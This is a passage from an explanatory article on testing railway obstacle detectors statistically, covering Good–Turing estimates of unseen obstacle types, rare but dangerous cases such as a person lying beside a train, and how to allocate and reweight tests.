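probability that the next obstacle is of a new type ≈ types seen once ÷ obstacles recorded.

If a railway has recorded 10,000 obstacles and 12 of them are of types seen only once, the probability that the next obstacle is of a new type is about 12 ÷ 10,000 = 0.12%. This is because, when each recorded obstacle is compared with the other 9,999, exactly 12 are of a type not found among the others. With only 12 such types, the estimate is rough, and the true probability could easily be 0.05% or 0.2%.

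If 0.12% of obstacles were of a new type and the detector missed them all, its miss rate would be at least twelve times the limit of 1 in 10,000. To stay within the limit, the detector would have to find about 92% of the new obstacles and miss none of the familiar ones.

The estimate depends on how finely the railway sorts its records. If it files everything unusual under "other obstacle", there may be no type that occurs only once, and the estimated probability of a new type is then zero. If it treats every object as a separate type, the estimate is 100%. A useful classification separates objects that a detector is likely to treat differently.

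The records must also come from a source other than the detector, such as track inspections and staff reports, and must not over-represent certain places or kinds of object.

A railway can use the Good–Turing estimate to judge whether unknown object types are rare enough to accept, or whether it needs a safeguard that doesn't rely on object types, such as a lidar check that the path is clear. The estimate can't be used to predict what the next new object will look like.

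### Typical encounters or dangerous ones

Wiesbrock argues that a single miss does not prove a detector defective, because a statistical system will always make some errors. He thinks critical and normal situations should appear in the test set as often as they occur in service. With such a test set, a rare but serious failure can go unnoticed.

Suppose 1 in 100,000 encounters involves a person lying beside a stationary train, and the detector misses every one of them. A representative set of 30,000 tests has only a 26% chance of including such a person. Even if the testers knew about this failure, the detector could still pass, because the failure would add only 1 in 100,000 to the miss rate, a tenth of the permitted total.

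Few people would accept that result, because the failure is systematic and someone lying beside a train is in serious danger when it moves off. Zoox issued a recall over a similar defect in its robotaxis, even though the situation was rare. An overall miss rate also treats all misses equally, whether the train hits a branch or a full bus. Wiesbrock himself defines risk as probability multiplied by severity, so one remedy is to multiply each case's probability by the collision's severity.

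Developers can also test rare cases deliberately and then reweight the results, as in the example with crouching people. Wiesbrock and Großmann propose dividing the tests among the cases so that the overall estimate becomes as precise as possible. The standard rule for this, Neyman allocation, is

tests for case c ∝ P(c) × √(m(c) × (1 − m(c))).

The published formula omits the square root, which shifts too many tests to cases with a high miss rate. In the reweighting example, the standard rule, which includes the square root, assigns about 2,360 of the 3,000 tests to people standing in clear weather, 520 to people standing in snow or fog and 120 to crouching people. The resulting estimate is as precise as one from about 3,760 representative tests.

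This division is designed for the average miss rate, so it assigns very few tests to a rare situation, however dangerous. The PEON's probabilities are also least certain for rare situations. If nobody knows whether people lie beside the train in 1 of 10,000 encounters or 1 of a million, the contribution of those encounters to the miss rate is uncertain by a factor of 100, and more tests of the detector will not reduce that uncertainty.

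A separate limit for each dangerous case avoids this difficulty, because the limit does not depend on how often the case occurs. Three hundred varied and independent tests without a miss would support a miss rate below 1% for people lying beside the train. A set of 30,000 representative tests could then support the overall rate, as long as the developers keep it separate from the images they use to find and fix failures. If they retrain the detector on the misses in that set, they need a new set to measure the new miss rate.
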